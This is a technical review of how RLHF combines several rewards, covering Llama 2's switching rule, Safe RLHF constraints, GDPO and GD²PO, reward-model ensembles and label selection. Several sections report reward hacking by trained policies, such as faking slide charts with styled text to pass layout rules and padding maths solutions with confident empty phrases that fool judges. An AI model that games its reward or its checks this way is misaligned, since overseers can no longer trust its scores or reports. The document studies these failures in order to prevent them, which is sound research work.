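| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
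|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Answer without the dangerous details | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Refusal | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, the full answer scores w, the refusal scores 1 − w, and the compromise scores 0.45. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so the compromise always loses. It would win under a rule such as "choose the most helpful response with a safety score of at least 0.4".

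### Switching between scores

Meta used a rule of this different kind for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that one reward model might struggle to judge both helpfulness and safety, so the company trained two. Each gave a score between 0 and 1, and the reward was

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response or if the safety score was below 0.15;
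- the helpfulness score otherwise.

On Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. If the same rates held on untagged prompts, training would have scored the other 45% of unsafe responses on helpfulness alone.

Under a switching rule, the harm from an error depends on whether it moves a score across the threshold. Meta converted the chosen score s to log(s / (1 − s)) before standardising it. If a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9, its converted reward is 2.2 with a safety score of 0.16 and −1.8 with a safety score of 0.14. An error of 0.02 across the threshold therefore changes this response's reward by 4 points, while scoring its safety at 0.8 instead of 0.3 doesn't change it. On tagged prompts, a refusal and a careful, useful answer earn the same reward if their safety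 scores are equal, so the rule doesn't discourage needless refusals there.

Meta's test results also suggest that the two aims conflict less often than the design implies. On safety comparisons where annotators thought one response was significantly better, the safety model picked that response 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%, so the two models agreed on at least 84% of these pairs. The helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons, which probably explains part of this agreement.

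A veto is a stricter form of switching. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to talk with simulated dementia patients. Five rewards measured performance, including whether each turn reduced the patient's distress, and a separate judge checked for safety violations. A conversation with a violation got a fixed advantage of −λ at every turn, regardless of its performance rewards.

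Song and colleagues argue that an unsafe conversation therefore always gets a lower advantage than a safe one. This is guaranteed only if λ is above 5, because each of the five performance rewards can contribute as little as −1. Because of the veto, one false alarm from the safety judge can also give the best conversation in a group the lowest advantage.

### Constraints

Safe RLHF instead treats safety as a limit that the policy must respect while it maximises helpfulness:

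maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The cost comes from a second learned model, and d is a safety margin. Crowdworkers labelled each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, and the cost model learned to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below zero. These labels give the cost a fixed zero point, which ordinary Bradley–Terry training lacks.

During training, the policy maximises reward − λ × cost, and the algorithm adjusts λ as it goes. In simple form,

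λ ← max(0, λ + step × (average cost + d))

With a step of 0.1 and no margin, an average cost of 2 would raise λ from 1.0 to 1.2, and an average cost of −1 would lower it to 0.9. The result is a weighted sum in which the weight on cost rises when the policy is too harmful and falls when it is safe enough. The developer chooses how much harm to allow, which is probably easier than choosing the weight directly.

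Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds. The share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges rated the model much more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the constraint, because each round also added new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

A comparison with fixed weights is more informative. The team trained models on reward − ν × cost with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare their responses with the starting model's. The lowest two weights and the highest three improved performance on one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the moving weight. The team tried no weights between 2 and 5, so it may have missed a better fixed weight.

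Because the constraint applies to the average cost, a policy can satisfy it and still produce serious failures. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 15 average −0.3, which meets the constraint. A policy could also meet an average safety target of 0.5 in the three-response example by alternating between full answers and refusals. Dai and colleagues began with a constraint on every response but replaced it because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a constraint of that kind. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors. HC-RLHF aims to guarantee safety with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

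None of these constraints corrects a faulty cost model. In Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. If it wrongly gives safe medical answers a high cost, the average cost rises and so does λ, which magnifies the error's effect on the policy.

Underestimated costs do less harm under a constraint than under a fixed weight. Once the policy meets the limit, the weight λ falls, so the policy gains less from finding responses whose cost the cost model underestimates.

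### The point where a score stops helping

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to prevent overoptimisation of a combined reward. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, compared the wording of each reply with a human's, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety as a proxy for true quality.

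Training on either reward alone first raised quality and then lowered it. The researchers call the score at which quality peaks the "proxy point". They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores, and it did not peak at the pair of proxy points found separately.

They attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards. If training on METEOR also raises the intent score, a policy may pass the useful range of one reward while still improving on the other. The right stopping point for each reward therefore depends on the other rewards in use. Training with the joint thresholds also gave better results than training with the separate ones.

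Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each score to equal its threshold. The weight on a reward can become negative, so training pushes a score back down if it rises above its threshold. This method beat PPO with fixed weights when the team gave each method ten preliminary runs for tuning. It also held up better when training ran three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

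These proxy points result from error rather than a trade-off between aims. METEOR stops tracking quality because similar wording is an imperfect sign of a good reply. Constraints can therefore limit the harm from a flawed reward as well as balance two aims, if the developer knows where the reward stops being useful.

Finding that point requires some access to true quality, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested only one small model with two rewards. Dai, Chen and colleagues object in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) that this approach keeps the policy near the starting model, so it may miss better responses that the reward model could still judge accurately.

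### Combined rewards in 2026

Developers now often mix these approaches. *GLM-5* (2026), a developer's technical report, describes general training with three aims: correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on the particular task. The training also combines rules, reward models that output a score, and language models that write an evaluation, so that each can offset the others' weaknesses. A single reward therefore combines different aims as well as different estimates of the same aim.

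*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) gives an exact rule for training an NVIDIA model to use tools. The reward is normally the share of required criteria that a response meets, c, less a deduction for prohibited content. If the model makes a forbidden change to its environment or causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes

0.25c − 0.25

A response that makes a forbidden change gets 0 even if it meets every criterion, the same as a harmless response that meets none. An attempt to reach the environment's backend or inject instructions gets −0.25. The weighted sum still makes fine distinctions between ordinary responses, but a policy can't make up for a serious violation by doing the task well.

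*CogEvol* (2026), a project that generates teaching materials, calculates the reward for slides as 0.6 times a score from a model that looks at the slide plus 0.4 times a score from layout rules. The rules went through five versions because the policy kept learning to exploit them. At one point it faked charts with styled text, which the rules for real charts didn't cover. Giving the rules less weight would have reduced the gain from these exploits, but the developers had to rewrite the rules to remove the error.

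### GDPO: comparing responses on each reward separately

Most of these systems add up the rewards before comparing responses. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO then discards useful information, for example when it compares two responses that each pass or fail two checks.

| Checks passed | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; one | 0, 1 | −0.707, +0.707 | −0.707, +0.707 |
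| None; both | 0, 2 | −0.707, +0.707 | −1.414, +1.414 |
| One; both | 1, 2 | −0.707, +0.707 | −0.707, +0.707 |
| First only; second only | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(These figures use the sample standard deviation. The version in earlier examples would give ±1 instead of ±0.707, with the same pattern.)

GRPO gives the first three rows identical advantages, although the gap in the second row is twice as large. GDPO standardises each reward within the group and adds the results:

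A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

It then standardises these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

The gain in information has limits. Liu and colleagues argue that GDPO gives non-zero advantages to three responses that each total 1, where the first two pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. Each reward's advantages are non-zero, but with equal weights they sum to zero for every response. This happens whenever every response passes exactly one of two checks, because the results of one check are then the reverse of the other's, and so are the advantages.

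GDPO also changes the relative weight of the rewards. Suppose that 15 of 16 responses pass a safety check and 8 pass an accuracy check. The standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.5, so after normalization the gap between passing and failing is 4.1 points for safety and 2.0 for accuracy, even with equal weights. A developer may welcome the extra weight on a rare safety failure, but the ratio depends on how many responses happen to pass, and it changes as the policy learns.

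In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. One reward checked the answer and the other checked the length. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model | Correct before, % | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before, % | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
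| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for all three models. It still left every model less accurate on AIME than before training, so accuracy and brevity did conflict. On easier benchmarks the differences were small, and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate.

When the team trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.2% to 40.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The finer distinctions may not explain this gain, because standardising the rewards separately also gave format much more influence. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, while the format reward ran only from 0 to 1.

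Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also preserves the difference between a group with total rewards of 0 and 1 and a group with totals of 0 and 2. But the smaller model trained this way never learned the required format, so preserving more distinctions is not enough to make training work well.

### When an easy reward dominates

In the mathematics experiments, both methods pushed the length reward close to its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Giving length less weight, the obvious remedy, clearly loosened the length limit only at a weight of 0.25. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points.

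For GRPO, the division by the standard deviation explains part of this. If every response in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels the weight on length. GDPO applies the weight after this division, so its results must have another cause. Perhaps writing less is so much easier to learn than solving harder problems that even a modest weight is enough to produce them.

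A more effective remedy was to give the length reward only to correct answers.

| Response | Plain sum | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer earns the same reward as a long correct one, and the condition prevents this. With GDPO, adding the condition raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose less, to 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers were too long. The condition also made the effects of changing the length weight more predictable.

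Other projects also make length rewards or penalties depend on the quality of the response. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives a bonus for conciseness only if a response is good enough. One Nemotron 3.5 Super run penalises length only in responses that score no better than their group's average. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), the developers wanted longer reasoning instead. They tried a plain reward for length and a penalty for missing a target length, but both failed, and they then limited the length bonus to correct answers.

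Making one reward conditional on another suits cases where one aim clearly comes first, but it makes errors in judging that aim more harmful. A wrong answer that the judge passes receives both rewards, and a correct answer that it fails receives neither. The correctness checks in the mathematics experiments were programs that compared final answers, so such mistakes were probably rare, but a learned reward model would make more of them.

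### GD²PO: discarding responses with conflicting rewards

GDPO still adds the separate advantages together, so opposite advantages cancel, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GD2PO*. A response with an advantage of +1.2 for helpfulness and −1.0 for safety has a total of only +0.2, which could also come from a response slightly above average on both. Their method, GD²PO, uses one of two filters to discard conflicted responses before the update.

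The hard filter discards any response with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another. The softer filter calculates how much of the signal survives the addition,

|Σ w_k A_k| / Σ |w_k A_k|

and keeps the response if the result is above a threshold τ. Advantages of +1.2 and −1.0 give 0.2/2.2 = 0.09, so the filter discards the response. Advantages of +1.5 and −0.1 give 1.4/1.6 = 0.88, which passes the τ = 0.8 used in the main experiments. With two equally weighted rewards, that threshold lets a response through only if the opposing advantage is less than a ninth of the larger one.

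GD²PO also multiplies the update for each prompt by the share of its responses that pass the filter. If only two of eight pass, their updates shrink to a quarter of their usual size.

Filtering changes the treatment of responses whose advantages only partly cancel. Suppose a dangerous answer has advantages of +1.0 for helpfulness and −1.4 for safety. GDPO's total of −0.4 would make the answer less likely, but GD²PO discards it. If the advantages cancel completely, filtering doesn't recover the signal, because a discarded response contributes nothing either. The policy can still learn from responses that are better or worse on both aims, but it learns nothing directly from the responses that most require a decision about the trade-off. GD²PO also gives less weight to the prompts that produce such responses.

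The team tested the method on tool use, with one reward for correct calls and another for longer reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct calls, with the standard deviation over five runs. The last column gives an estimated standard error for the method's gain over the better of GRPO and GDPO.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, hard filter | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
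| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 ± 3.2 | 50.9 ± 6.4 | 53.0 ± 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.2 ± 1.0 | 61.6 ± 2.0 | 62.9 ± 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 ± 3.1 | 55.4 ± 2.0 | 58.8 ± 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Filtering improved results for all three models, but for two of them the gains were smaller than their standard errors, so the evidence that it helps is weak. GDPO also did worse than plain GRPO on two of the models, so its advantage in its developers' own experiments may not generalize. With a third reward added for format, the softer filter did best, beating GDPO by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

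Liu and colleagues also tracked the share of responses with opposing advantages. In tool use, this share was high early in training and soon fell for some models, while for others the conflict lasted longer or peaked later. Conflict between helpfulness and safety persisted throughout training, which they attribute to a lasting tension between the two aims.

The way they measure conflict allows other explanations. In tool use, nearly every response eventually earned the full length reward. A reward that is the same for every response gives advantages of zero, which can't conflict with anything, so conflict can disappear without the policy finding a better balance. Learned scores for helpfulness and safety almost never tie, and noise alone can keep them in conflict. If two rewards are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of responses with opposite signs is

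1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

If two reward models had the same aim and each had as much independent noise as signal, their scores would have a correlation of 0.5 and conflict on a third of responses. Persistent conflict therefore doesn't show that the aims differ, and telling a real trade-off from an error requires other evidence.

### When one of the scores is wrong

Standardising each reward separately does protect against one kind of error. In the earlier example where one reward model gave the bad response C a score of 3.0, GDPO gets the direction of all three updates right.

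| Response | GRPO on the average | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| A (best) | −0.54 | +0.86 |
| B (decent) | −0.86 | +0.48 |
| C (bad) | +1.40 | −1.34 |

A wrong score, however large, can't raise C's advantage on that reward above √(G − 1), where G is the number of responses in the group. The limit is 1.41 for three responses, which is too little to outweigh the other two reward models, but it rises to 3.87 for 16 responses, which might be enough. Song and colleagues replace each score with its rank within the group, scaled from −1 to 1, so an extreme score counts no more than any other first-place score.

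GD²PO would learn nothing from this group. The faulty reward model's advantages have the opposite sign to the other two models' for all three responses, so the hard filter discards everything, as does the softer filter, even at τ = 0.5. No update is better than a wrong one, but here one faulty reward model has prevented a correct update that GDPO would have made.

Separate standardisation does more harm when a reward model's scores are mostly noise. Suppose an informative reward model ranks three responses correctly, scoring them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Another can't distinguish between them and scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.53.

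| Response | Informative model | Noisy model | Plain sum | Sum after standardising each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.40 | +0.16 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.51 | 1.11 | −0.27 |
| Worst | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.83 | +0.11 |

When the two models' rewards are simply added, the noise is too small to matter. When the rewards are standardised first, training raises the probability of the worst response almost as much as that of the best. Using ranks instead would not help, because the two models rank the responses in exactly opposite orders, so the ranks cancel.

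If a reward model's scores have variance T from real differences in quality and variance E from error, standardising divides the scores by √(T + E). A model whose variation is 90% error then has as much influence as one whose variation is 10% error, whereas reliability weighting would give the noisier model much less. The hard filter doesn't solve this either, because pure noise has the wrong sign about half the time, so the filter discards about half of the informative model's judgements at random.

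Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward. GDPO's experiments could not reveal this weakness because all the rewards came from programs, which give exact ties when responses don't differ on what they check. The Nemotron 3.5 Super runs avoid the problem by subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, but a reward with a wide range can then dominate the others.

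GD²PO's experiment on helpfulness and safety used two learned reward models for training and the same two to score the results. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 5.43 under GRPO, 5.60 under GDPO and 5.70 under GD²PO with the hard filter. If the policy had learned a phrase that the harmlessness model overrates, its score would also have risen. The results therefore show that GD²PO raises these two scores more than the other methods do, but not that its responses are more helpful or safer.

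Song and colleagues took more care over this. A Qwen model judged the conversations during training, and Claude Opus 4.7, from a different developer, scored the finished policies. They repeated the scoring with a DeepSeek model. A policy that had only learned to exploit the Qwen judge would have gained less under these judges, unless they made the same mistakes.

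## Errors that all the reward models share

An aggregation rule takes only the reward models' scores as input. Suppose five reward models all give 0.8 to a response written as a list and 0.6 to one written as a paragraph. The list may actually be better by 0.2, or it may be worse by 0.2, in which case all five models overrate it by 0.4 relative to the paragraph. The ten scores are the same in both cases, so any formula that combines them, such as the mean, the minimum or a reliability-weighted sum, gives the same result in both. Correcting such an error requires evidence from outside the set of reward models.

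Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the general version. Raising a response's true quality by any amount, and lowering every reward model's error by the same amount, leaves all the scores unchanged. They also split each error into a part c that all the models share and a part u that differs between models. If the two parts are unrelated, the error in the average of K scores has variance

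Var(c) + Var(u) / K

while the expected variance between the K scores is

Var(u) × (K − 1) / K

If the shared part makes up half of each model's error variance, averaging five models cuts the variance to 60% of its original value, compared with 20% for independent errors. Adding more models can't cut it below 50%. The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula, so it has no effect on a disagreement penalty.

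Afrin and Shihab also had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Using the plain mean of the judges' scores selected a correct answer for 12 problems. Using the minimum, a disagreement penalty, or weights fitted to the judges' errors selected one for 13, and using the best single judge selected one for 9. The rule for combining scores made almost no difference here, but the model that wrote the answers was very weak, and the rules might differ more on a task where correct answers are more common.

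### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Much of the support for this view came from experiments that Eisenstein and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024. They wanted to know how much reward models differ by chance alone. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text that the model learned from. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained version, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

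The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarising news articles without factual errors. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out examples like those they had trained on. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on dialogue and 91.3% on factual consistency, with standard deviations of less than one percentage point.

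The reward models differed much more when they had to pick the best of 16 new responses. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same response, which would happen 6% of the time by chance.

| Task | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 57% | 40% |
| Dialogue | 55% | 44% |

Reward models with the same pretraining had more errors in common than those with different pretraining. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points higher than a random summary. That gain was 89% as large when the summaries were scored by other models with the same pretraining, but only 76% as large when they were scored by models with different pretraining.

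During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses diverged further, especially under a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. The human labels had determined how to score familiar responses but gave much less guidance on the unfamiliar ones the policy was learning to write.

An ensemble should help if its reward models err differently, and it did. Eisenstein and colleagues compared an ensemble of five reward models that shared one pretraining run with an ensemble of five that were each pretrained separately. They used a larger T5 reward model to measure how often the response each ensemble selected beat one from the starting policy. These are the win rates for the largest reward models, using the mean score.

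| Reward used for selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The gap was far wider in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The next table gives the larger model's average score for dialogue policies trained on 220-million-parameter reward models.

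| Weight of the KL penalty | Single reward model | Five with the same pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The three rewards gave similar results when the penalty was strong. When it was weak, the policies trained on the single model and on the ensemble with shared pretraining both collapsed, while the policy trained on the more varied ensemble lost about a third of its peak score. Even the best ensemble only delayed overoptimisation.

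### The same bad habits

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the policies had learned to write, using 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining.

In dialogue, training on the ensemble raised the share of the policy's responses in list format to about 50%. Lists made up about 8% of both the human-preferred and the rejected responses, so the labels did not obviously favour them. Three of the five reward models, each used alone, raised the share to about the same level. The other two apparently rewarded lists less, but including them in the mean did not noticeably lower the share.

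Summaries of Reddit posts were twice as long after training, and so was the longest passage copied from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences.

Training for factual consistency made news summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any one of its members. Leaving out a number removes the risk of getting it wrong, so the reward models may have scored these summaries accurately for factuality, but none of them measured whether a summary was informative.

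Disagreement between the reward models grew during training, yet they went on rewarding the same habits. To see how both can happen at once, suppose that five reward models learn to add 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 points for every extra 100 characters in a summary. For summaries of ordinary length, the differences are tiny and the preference for length may be roughly correct. With 1,000 extra characters, the models add between 3 and 5 points, so they disagree by up to 2 points, but all five score the longer summary higher. Combining their scores doesn't remove the shared error. For each extra 100 characters, the mean rises by 0.40, the minimum by 0.30, and the mean less one standard deviation by 0.33. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.5, the combined score does start to fall with length, but only after 8,000 extra characters.

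Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. An ensemble estimates uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, where its members place that boundary slightly differently. Far from the training data, the members extrapolate the same trends, so the ensemble underestimates its uncertainty. A measure of distance from the training data, like the one in AdvPO, might flag an unusually long summary even if every reward model scored it highly.

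These results are less favourable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, probably in large part because the wrong labels in that study were random. People's choices contain patterns, such as the mild preference for longer summaries, that every reward model trained on them can learn. Coste's team also scored the policies with the same gold model that had supplied the labels, so if that model overrated length, longer responses would have scored higher.

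The judge in the T5 experiments had a milder form of the same weakness, because it was trained on the same human labels as the reward models it evaluated. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those labels, revealed more reward hacking.

### Reward models from different families

Pretraining five models from scratch just to build a reward is very expensive. Starting from language models that different companies have already released is a cheaper way to get variety.

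Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the choice of pretrained model affects which answers a reward model prefers. They took ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, and scored every word in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For the Gemma-based models, on average five of the ten top-scoring answers were about relationships, such as "Love", and none were about individual achievement or freedom. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 about individual achievement or freedom. The researchers traced the difference to the original pretrained models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on both families with identical data.

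Five reward models built on Llama would share a leaning inherited from Llama, and changing the fine-tuning seed could not reveal it. Combining reward models built on different base model families exposes the leaning, but part of the disagreement between them is then about values, and averaging their scores settles that part without anyone deciding which values should prevail.

Judges from different families can still share an error if they all follow the same instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks a training judge against the unanimous verdicts of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All three apply the same rubric as the training judge, so they can expose its misreadings of the rubric but not a flaw in the rubric itself. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes the problem of a flawed rubric. During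 training with a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that had been credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges that didn't use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested whether variety between families is enough. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics without showing it or its judge the correct answers. The judge read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of its probability of "Yes". When the policy acted as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but much later in training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

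The researchers then averaged the judgements of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way because the policy found empty phrases that most of the judges accepted.

A small amount of outside evidence worked much better. When the single judge could see the true answer for 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. One possible reason is that the reward was the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes". Suppose the judge gives a careful, correct solution a probability of 90% and a wrong one with a confident phrase 99%. The wrong solution's reward is then higher by log(0.99/0.90) = 0.10. If the judge can see the true answer, the probabilities might be 99% and 0.1%, which makes the wrong solution's reward 6.9 lower. With these invented figures, the wrong solution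 no longer gets a higher average reward once the judge sees the answers to about 1.4% of prompts. A reward limited to between 0 and 1 would need more labels, and labels are unusually easy to get in school mathematics.

### Asking people where the signals conflict

Human labels cost more than answers to school mathematics problems, so developers want to request them where they will help most. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, propose asking about responses on which the reward model and the policy conflict. They treat the policy's own probabilities as a second opinion, on the assumption that a strong language model tends to give good responses a higher probability. For each of N responses to a prompt, their conflict score is

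| (r − mean of r) / std of r − (log π − mean of log π) / std of log π |

where r is the reward and π is the probability that the policy gives the response. A response with a reward 1.5 standard deviations above average and a log-probability 0.5 below average scores 2.0.

The method has four steps.

1. The policy writes N responses to each prompt.
2. The algorithm compares the two rankings of those responses. If C pairs of responses come in the same order in both rankings and D pairs in opposite orders, the agreement is (C − D) / (C + D). With eight responses there are 28 pairs, and 10 in the same order would give −0.29. Only prompts with low agreement go forward.
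3. Of these, the algorithm selects the prompts whose average conflict score exceeds a threshold δ, starting with the highest if the labelling budget is too small for all of them.
4. People label the selected responses, the developers retrain the reward model on the labels, and the policy trains on the new reward. The cycle can then repeat.

The highest threshold in the experiments, 1.6, is hard to reach. If rewards and log-probabilities are roughly normally distributed, the average conflict score is about 1.1 when the two are unrelated and about 1.6 when they are exactly opposed.

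A conflict may mean that the reward model has relevant information the policy lacks, in which case training on the reward is useful, or that both lack it. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model that had never been trained on environmental harm gave a high score to a response advising a company on how to hide toxic waste. The algorithm can't tell these cases apart, so it sends both to people.

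To test the method, Liu and colleagues trained a policy with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 1 billion on largely different kinds of harm. They ran a similar experiment for helpfulness. GPT-4o or a larger reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels, and the larger model also scored the final policies. The table shows the results with GPT-4o's labels at the highest threshold for each task. For safety, a lower score is better.

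| Training | Safety (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Same number of labels, chosen at random | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| Labels chosen by conflict | −3.53 | 3.31 |

Choosing labels by conflict beat choosing the same number at random at every threshold the team reports. Raising the threshold also improved the results despite leaving fewer labels, which the team takes as evidence that more extreme conflicts are more informative. But the results from random samples also improved as those samples shrank by the same amount. The safety score, where lower is better, was 2.04 with the larger random sample that matched a threshold of 1.4 and −1.46 with the smaller one. Something other than the choice of examples must have contributed, such as harm from training the reward model on too many new labels. The conflict score may also depend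 on length, since a long response has a lower total probability than a short one regardless of quality.

The method compares one reward model with the policy, not reward models with one another, and it can't flag a response on which the reward model and the policy agree. Liu and colleagues consider agreement low-risk because they assume a strong policy. That assumption weakens during training because the policy learns to agree with the reward. In later rounds, the trained policy supplies the probabilities for the conflict score, so an error it has already learned to exploit will look like agreement.

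Asking people to label the responses on which several reward models disagree also misses errors that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving chose responses this way for language reward models and did no better than with random choices. Gleave and Irving suspected that their reward models were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model.

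*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) chooses labels by how much each one would change the policy's update. It starts from a method that needs no labels, in which the policy answers a question several times and training treats the most common answer as correct. The answers all come from the same model, so they share many errors. With this method, performance improved at first, then collapsed after the majority answers had become less and less accurate. When the researchers left out the questions with wrong majority answers, training stayed stable.

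Training on a wrong majority answer does more damage when a minority of the responses is right than when every response is wrong. Suppose that four responses give the answers 12, 12, 12 and 15. Training on the majority gives advantages of +0.58 to the first three and −1.73 to the last. If the true answer is 15, every sign is wrong, and the distance between these advantages and the correct ones (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 4. If the true answer is 20, all four responses are wrong, the correct update is zero, and the distance is 2. A label therefore helps most when a minority of the responses is right.

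Calculating this distance requires the true label, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to predict it. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the policy trains on the majority answers most likely to be right. The second estimates the distance for the remaining questions. Those with the largest predicted distances get true labels, and training skips the others. With labels for 20% of the questions, this method consistently outperformed training on majority answers alone and came much closer to the performance of training with every label. The classifiers learn from the labels collected so far, using the policy's internal states and response lengths as well as the vote. They can therefore learn to flag an answer as possibly wrong even when nearly all the responses share it, which a conflict score can't do.

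### Refreshing the reward models

A reward model learns from responses that an earlier version of the policy wrote. If developers collect new labels on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward models, they may catch a shared error soon after the policy begins to exploit it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this cycle. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion supplied the labels. Each round added labelled responses for 1,000 instructions. After the first round, policies far from the starting model (a KL divergence above about 200) had gold scores below zero. By the fourth round, policies at the same distance had positive scores. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained.

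Retraining on the labels from every round worked best, but the amount of training grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Averaging the old reward models with the new one helped little with 70-million-parameter models. With 160-million-parameter models, taking either the mean or the minimum of the successive models' scores worked almost as well as retraining on all the labels.

Refreshing the reward model doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round worked most reliably, though it discards earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round struggled to recover once they had overoptimised, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

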